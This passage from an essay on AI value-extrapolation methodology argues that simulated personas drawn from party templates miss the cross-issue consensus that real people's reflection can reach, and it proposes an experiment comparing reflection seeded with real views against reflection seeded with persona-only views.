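Suppose half of a country shares Joan's views and the other half agrees with Hank, who wants legal abortion, low taxes and strict gun laws. The country is evenly split on all three issues, and so is a simulated country where half the people hold the Democratic package and half hold the Republican one. If everyone adopts the outlook that requires the least change to their views, as in the toy calculation, nobody in the simulated country changes their mind, and it stays evenly split on all three issues.

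The outcome in the real country depends on which issue each group cares about least. If the Joans care least about guns and the Hanks care least about taxes, everyone ends up supporting high taxes and strict gun laws. If the reverse is true, everyone ends up supporting low taxes and loose gun laws. An AI that acted only on widely shared wishes would find a consensus in the real country but not in the simulation.

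The example is artificial, and other weights would leave the real country split as well. But reflection can plausibly produce agreement that an analyst using a template would miss. When real people deliberated at America in One Room, the parties moved closer on most of the disputed proposals. An analyst may also make the opposite error if the simulated members of a party all reason in the same way, and find agreement within the party that its real members would never reach.

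Templates also remove one of the main reasons for consulting the public. *Reflective Equilibrium: Individual or Public?* argues that public opinion is a better source of considered judgments about particular cases than philosophers' opinion, because it is "untainted by principled commitments". Simulated members of the public who answer from a shared ideology lack that advantage, because their judgments about cases come from its principles.

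### An experiment that nobody seems to have run

No published experiment appears to have compared reflection that starts from a person's real views with reflection that starts from simulated ones, and checked both against what the person came to think. Pohl and colleagues came closest by withholding people's first ratings from the models, but their participants read only a few comments on one topic at a time, which gave them no conflicts between issues to resolve.

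A proper test would start with people who hold unusual combinations of views and who give the same answers, with reasons, on at least two occasions. Over several weeks, an interviewer would point out possible conflicts between their reasons, offer arguments on each side, and record what they changed. One simulation would receive each person's original views and reasons, and another would receive only a demographic and political persona. Both would go through the same interviews.

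Researchers could then measure how far each simulation's final views were from the person's, and how many of the person's conflicts never came up in its reflection. They would need a control group that answered the questions again without the interviews, because some people would change their answers anyway. If both simulations ended equally close to the person, that would support the convergence objection, at least for this length of reflection. If the simulation with the real views ended closer, researchers could test whether the conflicts were responsible by adding a third simulation, with the person's real views on every issue except the conflicting ones and the party package's views on those.

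The participants could also judge the results. Yudkowsky counts an extrapolation as short if the person would readily agree with it once someone explained it. People may agree with almost anything a fluent model writes, so each participant should see their own simulated outcome mixed in with outcomes from other people's simulations, all unlabeled, and pick the one they would be willing to live by.
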